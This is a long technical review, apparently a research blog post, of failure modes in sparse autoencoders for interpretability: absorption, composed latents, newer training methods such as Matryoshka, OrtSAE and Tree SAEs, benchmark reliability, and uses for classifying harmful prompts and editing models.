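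The "a" latent also shows why the choice of similarity measure matters. Its direction at 2,048 latents has a similarity of about 0.9 to the final "a" direction, so comparing directions would match the two, even though the smaller SAE's latent misses most words in "ab". *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that two SAEs that both reconstruct perfectly can contain latents with identical directions that never fire together, or latents with perpendicular directions that always fire together. Of the Gemini latents at size 4,096, 73% survived when matched by direction and 60% when matched by activations.

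### Combinations that the tests do not cover

Prefixes, places and species all form hierarchies, where a larger dictionary is more likely to recover the simple features. A parent with ten children takes ten latents if each child's latent includes the parent, and 11 if they are separate, so the dictionary needs only one more latent to separate them. With colours and shapes, a larger dictionary instead has room for more latents that each represent a pairing. Peng and colleagues did not test any case of this kind.

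Their theory predicts that if the strengths of colour and shape vary freely and two latents may be active, separate colour and shape latents reconstruct every input exactly, so an SAE with a fixed limit of two gains nothing by using only one. The argument that SAEs learn combinations depends on a reward for using fewer latents than the input has features. A sparsity penalty provides that reward at every setting, but a fixed limit provides it only when the limit is below $K$, the number of features in the input. Nobody knows $K$ for a real model, and it surely varies between inputs.

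The use of embeddings is a more serious limit. Inside a language model, later layers use the activations, so researchers can remove a direction and see what changes, as Chanin and colleagues did with "short". A text embedding is the model's final output and is usually compared with other embeddings, so researchers have no later computation to check for whether the model treats "a" and "ab" separately. Peng and colleagues call tests on activations inside language models a natural next step.

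They also have no list of atoms, so they use the latents of the 131,072-latent Gemini SAE as stand-ins. One latent in the 4,096-latent SAE fires on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films. They approximate its direction with a sum of 17 directions from the largest SAE, which has a cosine similarity of 0.975 to the original. This sum explains 95% of the original direction, while 17 directions chosen from 131,072 random ones would explain only about 12%, so the two dictionaries are clearly related.

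However, Leask and colleagues did the reverse with their meta-SAE, which broke a large SAE's latents into directions like those of a small one. Their result makes the small dictionary look simple and the large one composed. The meta-SAE's fit was much rougher, which is some evidence that the large dictionary is the simpler one, but it had far fewer directions to choose from. A decomposition in either direction shows that the two dictionaries share structure, but not which one contains the simple features.

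### What the dispute is about

Several differences between the two papers come from what they measured.

| | Leask and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Tokens, mainly in GPT-2 Small | Whole texts, in two embedding models |
| Dictionary sizes | 768 to 98,304 | 512 to 131,072 |
| Active latents per input | 35 to 44 at every GPT-2 size | 32, rising to 128 |
| Main comparison | Larger SAE's latents missing from a smaller one | Smaller SAE's latents kept in all larger ones |

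The last row explains the most obvious conflict. In the stitching experiment, 43% of the larger SAE's latents were new. That is compatible with 70% of a smaller SAE's latents surviving, because a larger dictionary can keep most of a smaller one's entries while adding many others. The recovery principle requires new latents at each size as long as some atoms are missing. Both papers therefore agree that a small SAE is incomplete.

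Leask and colleagues found a match for 94% of latents between SAEs of the same size trained with different seeds, and Peng and colleagues found one for 54% in the 32,768-latent Gemini SAE. The results differ less than these figures suggest, because Leask and colleagues let several latents share a match, while Peng and colleagues required a separate match for each.

The number of active latents could explain part of the disagreement over composition. The largest GPT-2 dictionary had 128 times as many latents as the smallest, but its L0 was only 25% higher. If that L0 was below the number of features on a typical token, the molecule account predicts the composed latents that Leask and colleagues report. Peng and colleagues similarly suspect that the sparsity penalty was too strong in Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, where latents for places in San Francisco cluster around the Golden Gate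 Bridge latent. They suspect that the latents in this cluster share an atom for the region. In their own SAEs, the typical similarity between latents for "a" prefixes fell from 0.14 with 32,768 latents to 0.01 with 131,072, but $k$ also doubled, so either change could be the cause.

Researchers still disagree about whether composed latents in large SAEs are a fault of the settings or a lasting result of rewarding sparsity. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and note that they studied only two models and no very large SAEs. Peng and colleagues have good evidence that many latents are more stable than the usual account of splitting suggests, and some evidence that parent and child features can both have latents. They have not shown that the stable latents are atomic, or that the same happens inside a language model.

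No direct reply to the paper seems to have appeared yet. Training GPT-2 SAEs with 49,152 latents at several values of L0 and applying the same meta-SAE to each would provide evidence on the dispute and require fairly little compute. If the composed latents arise because L0 was set too low, latents such as "Einstein" should become harder to decompose as L0 rises. That result would not prove that they are atomic, but if they decomposed just as well at every L0, the case for scaling would be much weaker.

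## Training methods meant to prevent the failures

Several newer SAEs change the training objective or the architecture so that training no longer favours absorbed or combined latents, whereas changing the dictionary size or L0 leaves the objective as it is.

### Nested dictionaries

A narrow SAE has little room for specific latents, so its general latents stay mostly intact, but it misses rare features. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to get the benefits of narrow and wide dictionaries from one SAE. They named it after Russian nesting dolls because it contains several dictionaries, each inside the next. Training minimises the sum of their reconstruction errors:

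$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from only the first $m$ latents. A further term revives latents that have stopped firing. In the paper's main SAE, the five dictionaries had 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. The encoder computes each latent's activation once, and every reconstruction that includes the latent uses that value, so a latent that is inactive in the full dictionary is also inactive in the smaller ones.

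The nested loss penalizes absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains a latent for "starts with S", only the full dictionary contains a latent for "short", and the two features have perpendicular directions and strength 1. If the general latent fires on "short", the smallest dictionary misses only the part specific to the word, for a squared error of 1. If the general latent does not fire, the error is 2. The full dictionary can reconstruct the input exactly in both cases, so absorption does not increase the reconstruction error of an ordinary SAE. The nested loss discourages composed latents in the same way. A late "blue square" latent reduces the number of active latents only if the early latents for "blue" and "square" stay off, and then the smaller dictionaries reconstruct neither feature.

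Latents that enter at the same stage have no such protection from each other, because every reconstruction includes both or neither. More stages should therefore reduce absorption. Bussmann and colleagues compared three, five and ten stages, and absorption was highest with three and slightly lower with ten than with five. But with ten stages, the latents were harder to interpret and the language model predicted text noticeably less well from the reconstructions.

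In a toy model with features arranged in a tree, an ordinary SAE's parent latents did not fire when a child feature was active, while a Matryoshka SAE's did. Bussmann and colleagues found the same difference in a small language model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an ordinary SAE with 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent, and the latent for female words did not fire on it. A Matryoshka SAE with about 25,000 latents had specific latents for "Lily" and "Sue" and a general latent that fired on both.

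The main comparison used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAE greatly reduced absorption with only a small loss of explained variance, but took about 50% longer to train. In tests that remove one concept and check that others remain intact, it did better than all six types it was compared with. Composition fell less than absorption did. Meta-SAEs explained 42% of the variance of the Matryoshka SAE's decoder directions, compared with 55% for BatchTopK, so the latents still shared a lot of structure.

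Matryoshka SAEs showed no clear gain on the board-game tests with chess and Othello models. They did about as well as other types of SAE at low L0 and slightly worse at L0 above 150. Bussmann and colleagues point out that 150 active latents is a large number for the chess model, which has only 512 dimensions.

### Less absorption, more hedging

*OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Chanin and colleagues for another drawback of nesting, which is hedging in the small inner dictionaries. Hedging is hard to avoid because the nested loss trains the smallest dictionary as a narrow SAE.

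The calculation used earlier for one latent extends to this case. Let a general feature P have a latent in a small dictionary, and let a specific feature C, which accompanies P a fraction $q$ of the time and never occurs alone, have a latent only in the full one. P's latent has the decoder vector $p + \beta c$ and fires at 1. If the small dictionary's error has weight $w$ and the full dictionary's has weight 1, the average loss when P is present is

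$$w\left[q(1-\beta)^2 + (1-q)\beta^2\right] + (1-q)\beta^2$$

The last term is the full dictionary's error. When C is present, its latent can supply the missing $1-\beta$, but when C is absent, nothing removes the unwanted $\beta$. Ignoring the decoder bias, the loss is smallest at

$$\beta = \frac{wq}{1 + w - q}$$

For a C that accompanies P 20% of the time, this gives:

| Weight $w$ on the small dictionary | Extra loss if a pure latent for P goes silent | Best share of C in P's latent |
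|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary SAE) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.17 |

The last row corresponds to five equally weighted dictionaries of which only the largest contains C's latent. Giving the smaller dictionaries more weight discourages absorption but encourages hedging, and giving them less weight does the reverse. When Bussmann and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries less weight, the language model's predictions from the reconstructions improved, but absorption increased. They did not measure hedging, so the experiment confirms only the effect on absorption.

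Whether a hedged or an absorbed latent is better depends on how it is used. A hedged "starts with S" latent still fires on "short", but editing the model with it also adds traces of other features. An absorbed latent has a cleaner direction but doesn't fire on some words that start with S.

Martin-Linares and Ling (2025), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, addressed a different weakness: even Matryoshka latents vary between training runs. After each run, they scored the latents in the smallest dictionary by multiplying each activation by the gradient of the model's next-token loss along the latent's decoder direction. They kept the smallest set of latents that accounted for 90% of the total score, froze their encoder directions and retrained everything else. After seven rounds on Gemma 2 2B, 197 latents had been selected in both of the last two rounds.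 New SAEs built around this core of latents improved on several SAEBench scores. Unlike ordinary SAE training, the selection depends on the model's predictions as well as on reconstruction. However, if a frozen direction mixes two features, every later SAE inherits the mixture. In the main version, the core latents were also exempt from the sparsity limit, which complicates comparison with ordinary SAEs.

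### Pushing decoder directions apart

In *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, Till had proposed penalising similar decoder directions, and the toy test of that idea failed. Korznikov and colleagues revived it in OrtSAE, short for orthogonal SAE, with a penalty that depends on each latent's nearest neighbour instead of the average over all pairs:

$$L_{\text{orth}} = \text{average over latents } i \text{ of } \left(\max_{j \ne i} \cos(d_i, d_j)\right)^2$$

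The difference matters in a large dictionary, where nearly all pairs are almost perpendicular and an average would hide the few that are not. In the nine-latent SAE for coloured shapes, "blue square" and "blue circle" have a cosine similarity of 0.5, so each latent has a penalty of 0.25. Six separate latents for perpendicular colours and shapes have no penalty. A fully absorbing latent, which combines the specific and general directions equally, has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to the general latent and a penalty of 0.5.

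At each training step, OrtSAE shuffles the latents into random groups of 8,192 and looks for each latent's nearest neighbour only within its group. For a dictionary of 65,536, this makes eight groups and takes about 540 million similarities, compared with about 4.3 billion for comparing every latent with every other. Two similar latents fall into the same group at about one step in eight, so the penalty still applies to them many times over a long training run. The group size stays fixed as the dictionary grows, so the number of similarities grows linearly with dictionary size rather than quadratically. Applying the penalty only at every fifth step, five times as strongly, worked about as well.

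Korznikov and colleagues tested OrtSAE mainly on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. At an L0 of 70, absorption was 65% lower and composition 15% lower than in traditional SAEs. OrtSAE explained slightly less variance than BatchTopK but about 2% more than Matryoshka, and all three had similar interpretability scores. OrtSAE also did 6% better than traditional SAEs at removing a misleading correlation from a classifier, with no clear change on other practical tests. Korznikov and colleagues describe the reductions in absorption and composition as similar to those from Matryoshka SAEs, without the extra computation during training.

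The absorption result is more informative than the composition score. That score comes from a meta-SAE, which looks for shared parts in the same decoder directions that the penalty pushes apart, so it would fall even if the penalty had only distorted the latents. The average similarity between a decoder direction and its nearest neighbour was 2.7 times lower than for BatchTopK, close to that of random directions. Korznikov and colleagues count this as a success, but if a network stores related features in overlapping directions, as in the earlier example of the scientists, the penalty would move a correct dictionary's directions away from the network's own.

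Later methods are designed to be more selective. *MetaSAEs* trains the main SAE together with a meta-SAE and penalises latents that the meta-SAE can rebuild from a few shared parts. This targets composition more directly than penalising similarity does, although it would still partly penalise the latents for scientists. *C2R* (2026) applies its penalty to activations instead of decoder weights. The paper argues that a uniform penalty like OrtSAE's can destroy latents for rare features early in training, and reports further improvement from combining the two methods.

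### Explicit parents and children

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds into the SAE which general latent goes with which specific one, a relation that neither nesting nor separation specifies. The method arranges the latents in layers and assigns each one either a parent in an earlier layer or no parent. A latent with a parent can fire only if its parent fires. The method also adds up the reconstruction errors after each layer, as in a Matryoshka SAE.

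They argue that firing patterns alone are poor evidence of a parent–child relation. One latent in their SAE fires mainly on words for times, such as "today" and "morning". A test based on firing patterns identified three latents as its children, two for narrower kinds of time word and one for political words such as "Republican". The political latent was included because the time latent happened to fire weakly whenever it did. Another latent, with no clear meaning, fired on 20% of all tokens, so it looked like the parent of many others.

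Cao and colleagues therefore also train a probe for the child's concept and require both latents' decoder directions to be similar to the probe's. The political latent fails because its probe's direction has little similarity to the time latent's. Summing the reconstruction errors is meant to produce pairs that pass, because the parent has to help reconstruct the child's inputs before the child's latent is available.

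Fixed assignments would leave many latents under parents that rarely fire. For each parent, Cao and colleagues add up the training loss on the inputs where it fires. They then assign children one at a time, each to the parent that would have the highest loss per child after receiving it. With totals of 12 and 5 and four children to place, the first parent gets three children and the second gets one. They periodically use this rule during training to move latents that have not fired for 10 million tokens. In a four-layer test, reassignment brought the share of dead latents close to zero, compared with 8% in one layer without it.

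A latent cannot fully absorb its assigned parent, because the parent must be active whenever the child fires. But the parent's activation only has to be above zero, so partial absorption remains possible. Each latent also has only one parent. "Short" is both an adjective and a word that starts with S, so a latent for "short" whose parent is "adjective" could still keep the "starts with S" latent from firing. Only the layered reconstruction loss discourages this, and the calculation above suggests that this loss also encourages hedging. Cao and colleagues did not measure hedging.

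They compared SAEs with 24,576 latents on layer 5 of GPT-2 Small:

| | Tree SAE compared with TopK | Tree SAE compared with Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption and splitting | Better | Similar |
| Composition | Better | Slightly worse |
| Reconstruction | Better | Better |
| Parent–child pairs that meet both conditions | Many more | Many more |

The last row favours the Tree SAE because its architecture and loss target those two conditions. Its main drawback was that it had more dead latents than other SAEs, despite the reassignment. The main runs used the usual revival term only for the first layer because this improved reconstruction, though it left more latents dead. Some learned pairs still failed the second condition.

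*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) described an SAE with separate top-level and low-level features before Cao and colleagues called theirs the first designed to model hierarchies directly. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a related kind of gate, which lets each latent fire only if two simpler units both do. On Gemma 2 2B, this design showed less absorption than the SAEs chosen for comparison.

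### A benchmark with known features

The first-letter test covers only one family of features, and other SAEBench scores vary so much between training runs that small improvements are hard to distinguish from noise. *SynthSAEBench* (February 2026) instead compares SAEs on synthetic data with far more features than earlier toy models had. Its standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and an average of 34 are active on each input. Firing probabilities range from 40% down to 0.05% and fall off roughly as word frequencies do.

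The data contain both hierarchies and correlations. The hierarchies are 128 trees of 85 features each, or 10,880 features in all. Each parent has four children, and each tree extends three levels below its root. A child can fire only when its parent does, and two children of the same parent never fire together. A child's strength also rises and falls with its parent's, which makes absorption easy because a single latent can carry both features in a nearly fixed proportion. To create correlations, the benchmark draws a random number for every feature from a correlated normal distribution and activates the feature if the number exceeds a threshold.

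Two scores measure recovery. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the average absolute cosine similarity between decoder directions and true features, matched one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. The F1 score measures how well each latent detects the feature it most resembles, averaged over all latents.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who created the benchmark, trained five types of SAE with 4,096 latents each, at L0 values from 15 to 45. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 despite poor explained variance. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs scored similarly on all three measures. The best F1 was about 0.88, while logistic-regression probes for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974. The SAEs therefore failed to extract some of the information available in the activations, at least for the common features. Raising L0 increased recall but lowered precision, as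 in the first-letter experiments.

None of these SAEs could have recovered every feature, because they had one latent for every four features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this ratio because SAEs for language models are probably also too narrow. The F1 of 0.88 measures how well the existing latents detect features, and features without a latent do not lower it.

The fifth type, introduced in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), has an encoder based on matching pursuit, an older algorithm for sparse decomposition. An ordinary encoder scores all latents at once. Matching pursuit picks the latent whose direction best fits the activation vector, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on the remainder until it has picked $k$ latents. This is meant to let the encoder find specific features after it has subtracted a general one. Matching-pursuit SAEs had the highest explained variance of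 the five types, but poor MCC and F1.

To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features fixed. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions, and this overlap lowered explained variance for every type except matching pursuit. For matching pursuit, explained variance rose while MCC and F1 fell. The encoder was evidently fitting the remainder with latents for inactive features that happened to point in a similar direction. Such latents are easier to find with fewer dimensions. The best of 4,096 random directions explains about 5% of an arbitrary vector in 256 dimensions, but less than 1% in 1,536. A simple encoder is less able to exploit these accidental overlaps, which may be one reason more powerful encoders have rarely produced better latents.

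### From synthetic data to language models

The benchmark's ranking of methods agrees with several results from language models. As in the benchmark, Matryoshka SAEs had worse reconstruction but better latents on Gemma, while matching pursuit had better reconstruction but worse latents on GPT-2. In Cao and colleagues' comparison, matching pursuit had the best reconstruction but did worse than TopK on absorption, splitting and composition. Most of these patterns were known before the benchmark appeared, so the agreement shows that the synthetic data are realistic in some respects but doesn't show that the benchmark can predict how a new method will perform.

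The ranking also differs between studies. In the *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* runs on SynthSAEBench data, Matryoshka came last and TopK first. Matryoshka came first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's comparison, which did not include TopK. They also found that many Matryoshka latents almost never fired at low L0, and added a separate revival term for each nested dictionary, which helped. Training differences of this kind may explain why the two studies ranked Matryoshka differently.

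The ranking stayed the same when the correlations changed and when the hierarchy was deeper, but when feature strengths varied widely, the old L1 SAEs had the best MCC. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could not explain this, and nobody knows how much feature strengths vary in a real model.

They describe the benchmark as a lower bound, arguing that an SAE that fails when every feature is a linear direction is very unlikely to work on a language model. That seems too strong, because real activations could be easier in other ways, such as by having less overlap between features. On average, each synthetic feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. They estimate that a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would need a billion features to have that much overlap, and that a model with 6,000 dimensions would have less even with ten trillion features.

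## What the failures mean for using sparse autoencoders

How much a composed or missing feature matters depends on what someone wants from the SAE. An alarm for dangerous requests needs a latent that fires on every such request. A researcher looking for ideas about why a model misbehaves can tolerate many bad latents if a few point to the right explanation.

### Detecting a known concept

Because of absorption and missing features, a latent's silence is weak evidence that a concept is absent.

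If a concept is rare and its latent seldom fires by mistake, the probability that the concept is present when the latent is silent is roughly the concept's base rate times one minus the latent's recall. Suppose 1% of the requests to a chatbot are harmful, and a latent fires on 70% of those. When the latent is silent, the probability that a request is harmful falls only to about 0.3%. With 99% recall, it would fall to about 0.01%.

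Absorption also makes the misses systematic. If the latent missed 30% of harmful requests at random, it would miss all five rewordings of the same request only about once in 400 times. But if it stays off for requests about a certain poison because that poison has its own latent, it will miss all five rewordings of such a request.

In a March 2025 progress update from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared SAEs with linear probes at recognising harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The 4,046 training prompts included harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are additions meant to make a model comply with something it would normally refuse. They also included harmless tasks that looked harmful, such as counting the words in a dangerous request. The 3,850 test prompts came from other sources and disguised the intent in different ways. The team thought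 SAEs might do better than probes here, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful latents should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new kinds of prompt. No single latent could fit even the training prompts. A classifier using about 20 latents could fit them, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the new prompts.

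They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction, and its result is the most relevant to missing features. This probe also did significantly worse than the original probe on new prompts, so the SAE had apparently discarded some of the relevant information. If the SAE had only divided harmful intent among many latents, as the nine-latent SAE divided "triangle", the probe could still have found it, because the reconstruction adds all the latents' contributions together. The result doesn't show that the SAE missed a single "harmful intent" feature, since the original probe may have combined many properties, of which the SAE lost some.

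The SAEs' training text explains part of the gap. Google DeepMind trained the original SAEs on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, without any replies from the chat model. Further training on real chats closed about half the gap. Training from scratch on chats did about as well, and adding the probe's training prompts to the chat data made no significant difference.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected in the comments that even a perfect SAE might not give classifiers that generalise better than ordinary probes. In his view, the experiment tested whether basing a classifier on a few sensible concepts helps, which is not a claim about SAEs. His objection is fair for the 20-latent classifier, but it applies less to the probe on the reconstruction, which could draw on every latent.

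*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar result in a broader study of 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. The study compared classifiers trained on Gemma 2 9B's activations with classifiers trained on the latents of an SAE for the same model. It repeated the comparison with few examples, unbalanced classes and wrong labels. Averaged over the tasks, the SAE classifiers did worse than logistic regression on the activations in every setting.

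The SAE classifiers won on some individual tasks, but in the same study, adding them as an option to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. A follow-up post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, describes a repeated pattern in which SAEs looked promising until someone found a stronger method to compare them with.

Peng and colleagues point out in their position paper that an SAE's latents cannot contain more information than the activations they come from. With enough labelled examples, a classifier trained on the activations should therefore do at least as well as one trained on the latents. An SAE could still help by making the information easier to find from few examples, but the study found no such benefit on average. Classifiers that use a single latent do even worse. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran a version of the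 113 tasks on an SAE with about 65,000 latents for the smaller Gemma 2 2B. Classifiers using one latent were right 76% of the time, and those using five, 80%.

### Explaining and editing a model

The passages that most strongly activate a composed latent share several properties, and its label may mention only one. If someone labels a "blue square" latent "square" and uses it to make a model describe a square, the edit adds as much blue as square. Editing with a hedged latent has the same side effect, but milder.

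Absorption can make an edit do too little, as in the first-letter experiments, or too much, because removing the latent for "short" also removes the information about the word's first letter.

Peng and colleagues also summarise a comparison by Wu and colleagues, who tried to make a model mention a given concept in its answers. Prompting and fine-tuning both worked better than increasing an SAE latent. Wu and colleagues chose the latent that best predicted whether the concept was present, which tests when a latent fires but not what its decoder direction adds.

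An explanation often names several latents, which raises the question of whether their effects add up. The decoder simply sums their contributions to the activation vector, but the layers that follow are not linear. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, took the 16 most active latents on a prompt, removed different subsets of them and measured some behaviour, such as the model's preference for the correct verb form. They then fitted an additive model:

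$$g(S) \approx \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i$$

Here $S$ is the set of latents left in place, $g(S)$ is the measured behaviour and $\theta_i$ is the estimated effect of latent $i$. The model was fitted on 256 subsets and tested on 128 others.

Across three language models and six behaviours, the predictions ranked the unseen subsets almost perfectly, with an average rank correlation of 0.978. Adding a term for each pair of latents raised the correlation to 0.996. So the effects of removing active latents mostly add up. However, the estimates came from hundreds of combinations, and removing each latent only once, with all the others in place, may give worse predictions. For instance, if two latents carry the same information, removing either one alone may change nothing, while removing both changes the answer.

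Ma and colleagues also mixed the 16 contributions into 16 new vectors with the same sum. The SAE's contributions were closer to additive than the mixed vectors in all 18 cases. For verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the additive model left about 2% of the variation unexplained for the SAE's contributions and 12% for the mixed ones. This is some evidence that the latents reflect divisions that matter to the later layers, but not that the latents are atomic, because a "blue square" latent would probably also do better than a random blend of 16 latents.

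Adding latents worked much less well. Researchers combined 16 published steering directions in Llama 3.1 8B. These are decoder directions added to the model's activations to change its behaviour. They measured the effect on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

| | Rank correlation | Variation left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Single effects only | 0.59 | 64% |
| Single effects and pairs | 0.78 | 39% |

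One possible reason is that steering pushes activations further from their usual values. Halving the amounts removed in the first experiment improved the additive predictions in eight of nine cases, which fits this explanation. Anyone who combines several edits therefore has to test them together.

If latents stood for separate properties, changing "This is a shovel" to "This is a yellow shovel" should add latents for yellow and keep those for shovel. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tested this with 200 nouns and up to five adjectives each. Adding adjectives typically switched off 20–60% of the latents that were active on the noun alone, and the share grew with the number of adjectives. In the paper's synthetic data, by contrast, wide enough SAEs mostly kept the original latents active.

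Absorption would explain some of this if "yellow shovel" activated a narrower latent. But Matryoshka SAEs, which greatly reduce absorption, behaved much like the others, so Bolik and colleagues doubt that absorption is the main cause. When they applied the same SAE to earlier layers, it detected up to about 60% of the lost latents, so in some cases the network may have used the information earlier and then dropped it.

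The test counts a latent just above its threshold the same as a strong one, so some of the losses may be trivial. The network itself may also represent a noun differently after an adjective. Still, the result is a reason not to read the list of active latents as a list of the concepts in a text. In a separate test, the overlap between two words' active latents was almost unrelated to people's judgements of how typical an example is of its category, such as whether a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin.

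### Claims about the network's own units

A stronger claim is that an SAE's latents are the units in which the network itself computes. If so, training the SAE again with a different random seed should return mostly the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only about 30% were shared between such runs, according to Chanin. That is well below the 54% reported earlier for Gemini embeddings and the 94% for GPT-2, so the share depends on the model, the dictionary and the definition of a match.

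Latents that don't recur across SAEs may still represent real features. Suppose a network has $M$ features and each SAE learns $m$ of them at random. Two SAEs would then share a fraction $m/M$ of their latents on average, so an overlap of 30% could mean that the network has about 3.3 times as many features as each SAE has latents. This explanation works best for features of similar frequency and strength, because otherwise both SAEs should tend to learn the same ones.

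One SAE cannot give a complete list of a network's units, and a latent's absence from one training run is weak evidence that the network lacks the feature. When an argument depends on a latent, retraining the SAE to see whether the latent recurs is a useful check, although composed latents can recur too.

### Whether standard scores would reveal the failures

Korznikov and colleagues, who used synthetic data to show that explained variance is a poor measure of recovery, also tested other common scores on language models. They trained SAEs in which some parts were held at or near random values. Interpretability scores measure how well a language model can predict, from a description of a latent, which texts activate it. On this measure, the best partly random SAE scored 0.87 and the fully trained one 0.90. The scores for classifying text with a single latent were 0.69 and 0.72, respectively.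 Another test edits facts by swapping some of the latents' values for one city with those for another. A successful edit might make the model place Paris in Japan but still expect its people to speak French. The editing scores were 0.73 for the partly random SAE and 0.72 for the fully trained one.

No single partly random SAE achieved all of these scores. The table shows the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B.

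| SAE | Explained variance | Single-latent accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder directions keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to random starting directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| The same, with a similarity of at least 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Decoder directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder directions fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

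Training helps, but by small margins. Across the models and layers tested, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons of single-latent accuracy and 20 of 30 comparisons of editing. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, and the SAE with a random decoder achieved nearly nine-tenths of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing.

These results are less damaging than they sound, because the SAE with a random decoder still has a trained encoder. Both the interpretability score and single-latent accuracy depend only on when latents fire. The results show that a latent can fire on an intelligible set of texts even if its decoder direction is arbitrary. When the encoder was random instead, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

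The limit of 0.8 also leaves a lot of room for learning. A decoder direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that point. The closest of 73,728 random directions would reach only about 0.09. In the table, the editing score fell when the limit was tighter and fell much further when the directions could not move, so learning the directions does improve this score to some extent.

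Even so, an SAE can do well on these tests when none of its decoder directions closely matches a feature, so good scores do not show that it has avoided composed or missing features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that anyone proposing a new SAE should report how far it beats such baselines.

Chanin tested whether SAEBench scores are reliable enough to compare SAEs. He scored the same SAE five times with different seeds and found that, with one run each, two SAEs would have to differ by 0.035 in single-latent accuracy for the difference to be reliable. The 0.03 gap between the trained and partly random SAEs is below this threshold, although Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three training runs. When Chanin replaced SAEBench's original five datasets with the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues, a difference of 0.004 was enough.

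He then used SynthSAEBench data to check whether SAEs with higher scores recover known features better. Classification accuracy mostly rose with recovery, but it levelled off while the SAEs still differed in how well they recovered the features. When classifiers for single features could use 16 latents, almost every SAE scored above 99%, but the average similarity between decoder directions and true features was only 0.56 to 0.79 in the same SAEs.

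Two other tests failed badly. Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents most important to one concept and checks whether classifiers for related concepts still work. At its usual setting, its scores had a correlation of −0.03 with the SAEs' similarity to the true features. Spurious correlation removal uses latents to remove an unwanted cue, such as gender, from a classifier of professions. On this test, 11 of 35 trained SAEs scored higher than an artificial one that had perfect directions and activations for the features it covered. On Gemma 2 2B, scores on both tests fell during training when the tests removed 500 latents.

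This weakens some of the evidence for newer training methods, since the papers on Matryoshka SAEs and OrtSAE reported gains on these kinds of tests. Small improvements are hard to establish on the other tests too. Chanin compared four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, each trained with three seeds. The differences between variants were clearly larger than the noise on only seven of 34 measures, four of which measured reconstruction.

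He did not audit the tests for absorption and composition, because they diagnose particular failures instead of measuring overall quality. A good general score does not rule out those failures, so anyone worried about them has to run such tests separately.

### Finding unknown concepts

A probe needs labelled examples, so someone has to name the concept first. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are most useful when nobody can do this. The negative results on detection and steering come from tasks where the researcher supplies the concept, while the successes they cite come from looking for unknown concepts. For example, one project used SAEs to look for concepts that predict which news headlines attract readers or which party a member of Congress belongs to. Lindsey and colleagues used a related method to study which concepts a language model represents after writing the first line of a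 poem.

A latent with poor recall can still be useful for this, because it only has to suggest a hypothesis. Researchers can then test the hypothesis by labelling new examples, training a probe or intervening on the model. In an otherwise disappointing project, Smith and colleagues learned from their SAE classifiers that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. They removed these differences before the main comparison. This also helped the ordinary probe, which could no longer learn them by mistake.

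It is less certain that SAEs are better than other methods of discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could also identify misleading patterns in data. Marks mentions that ordinary semantic search was a good alternative in an exercise where teams tried to find a model's hidden objective. Another commenter compared SAEs to clustering methods, which are useful for generating ideas but aren't claimed to find a network's true directions. They added that it was unclear whether SAEs generate ideas better than methods that only need a model's inputs and outputs.

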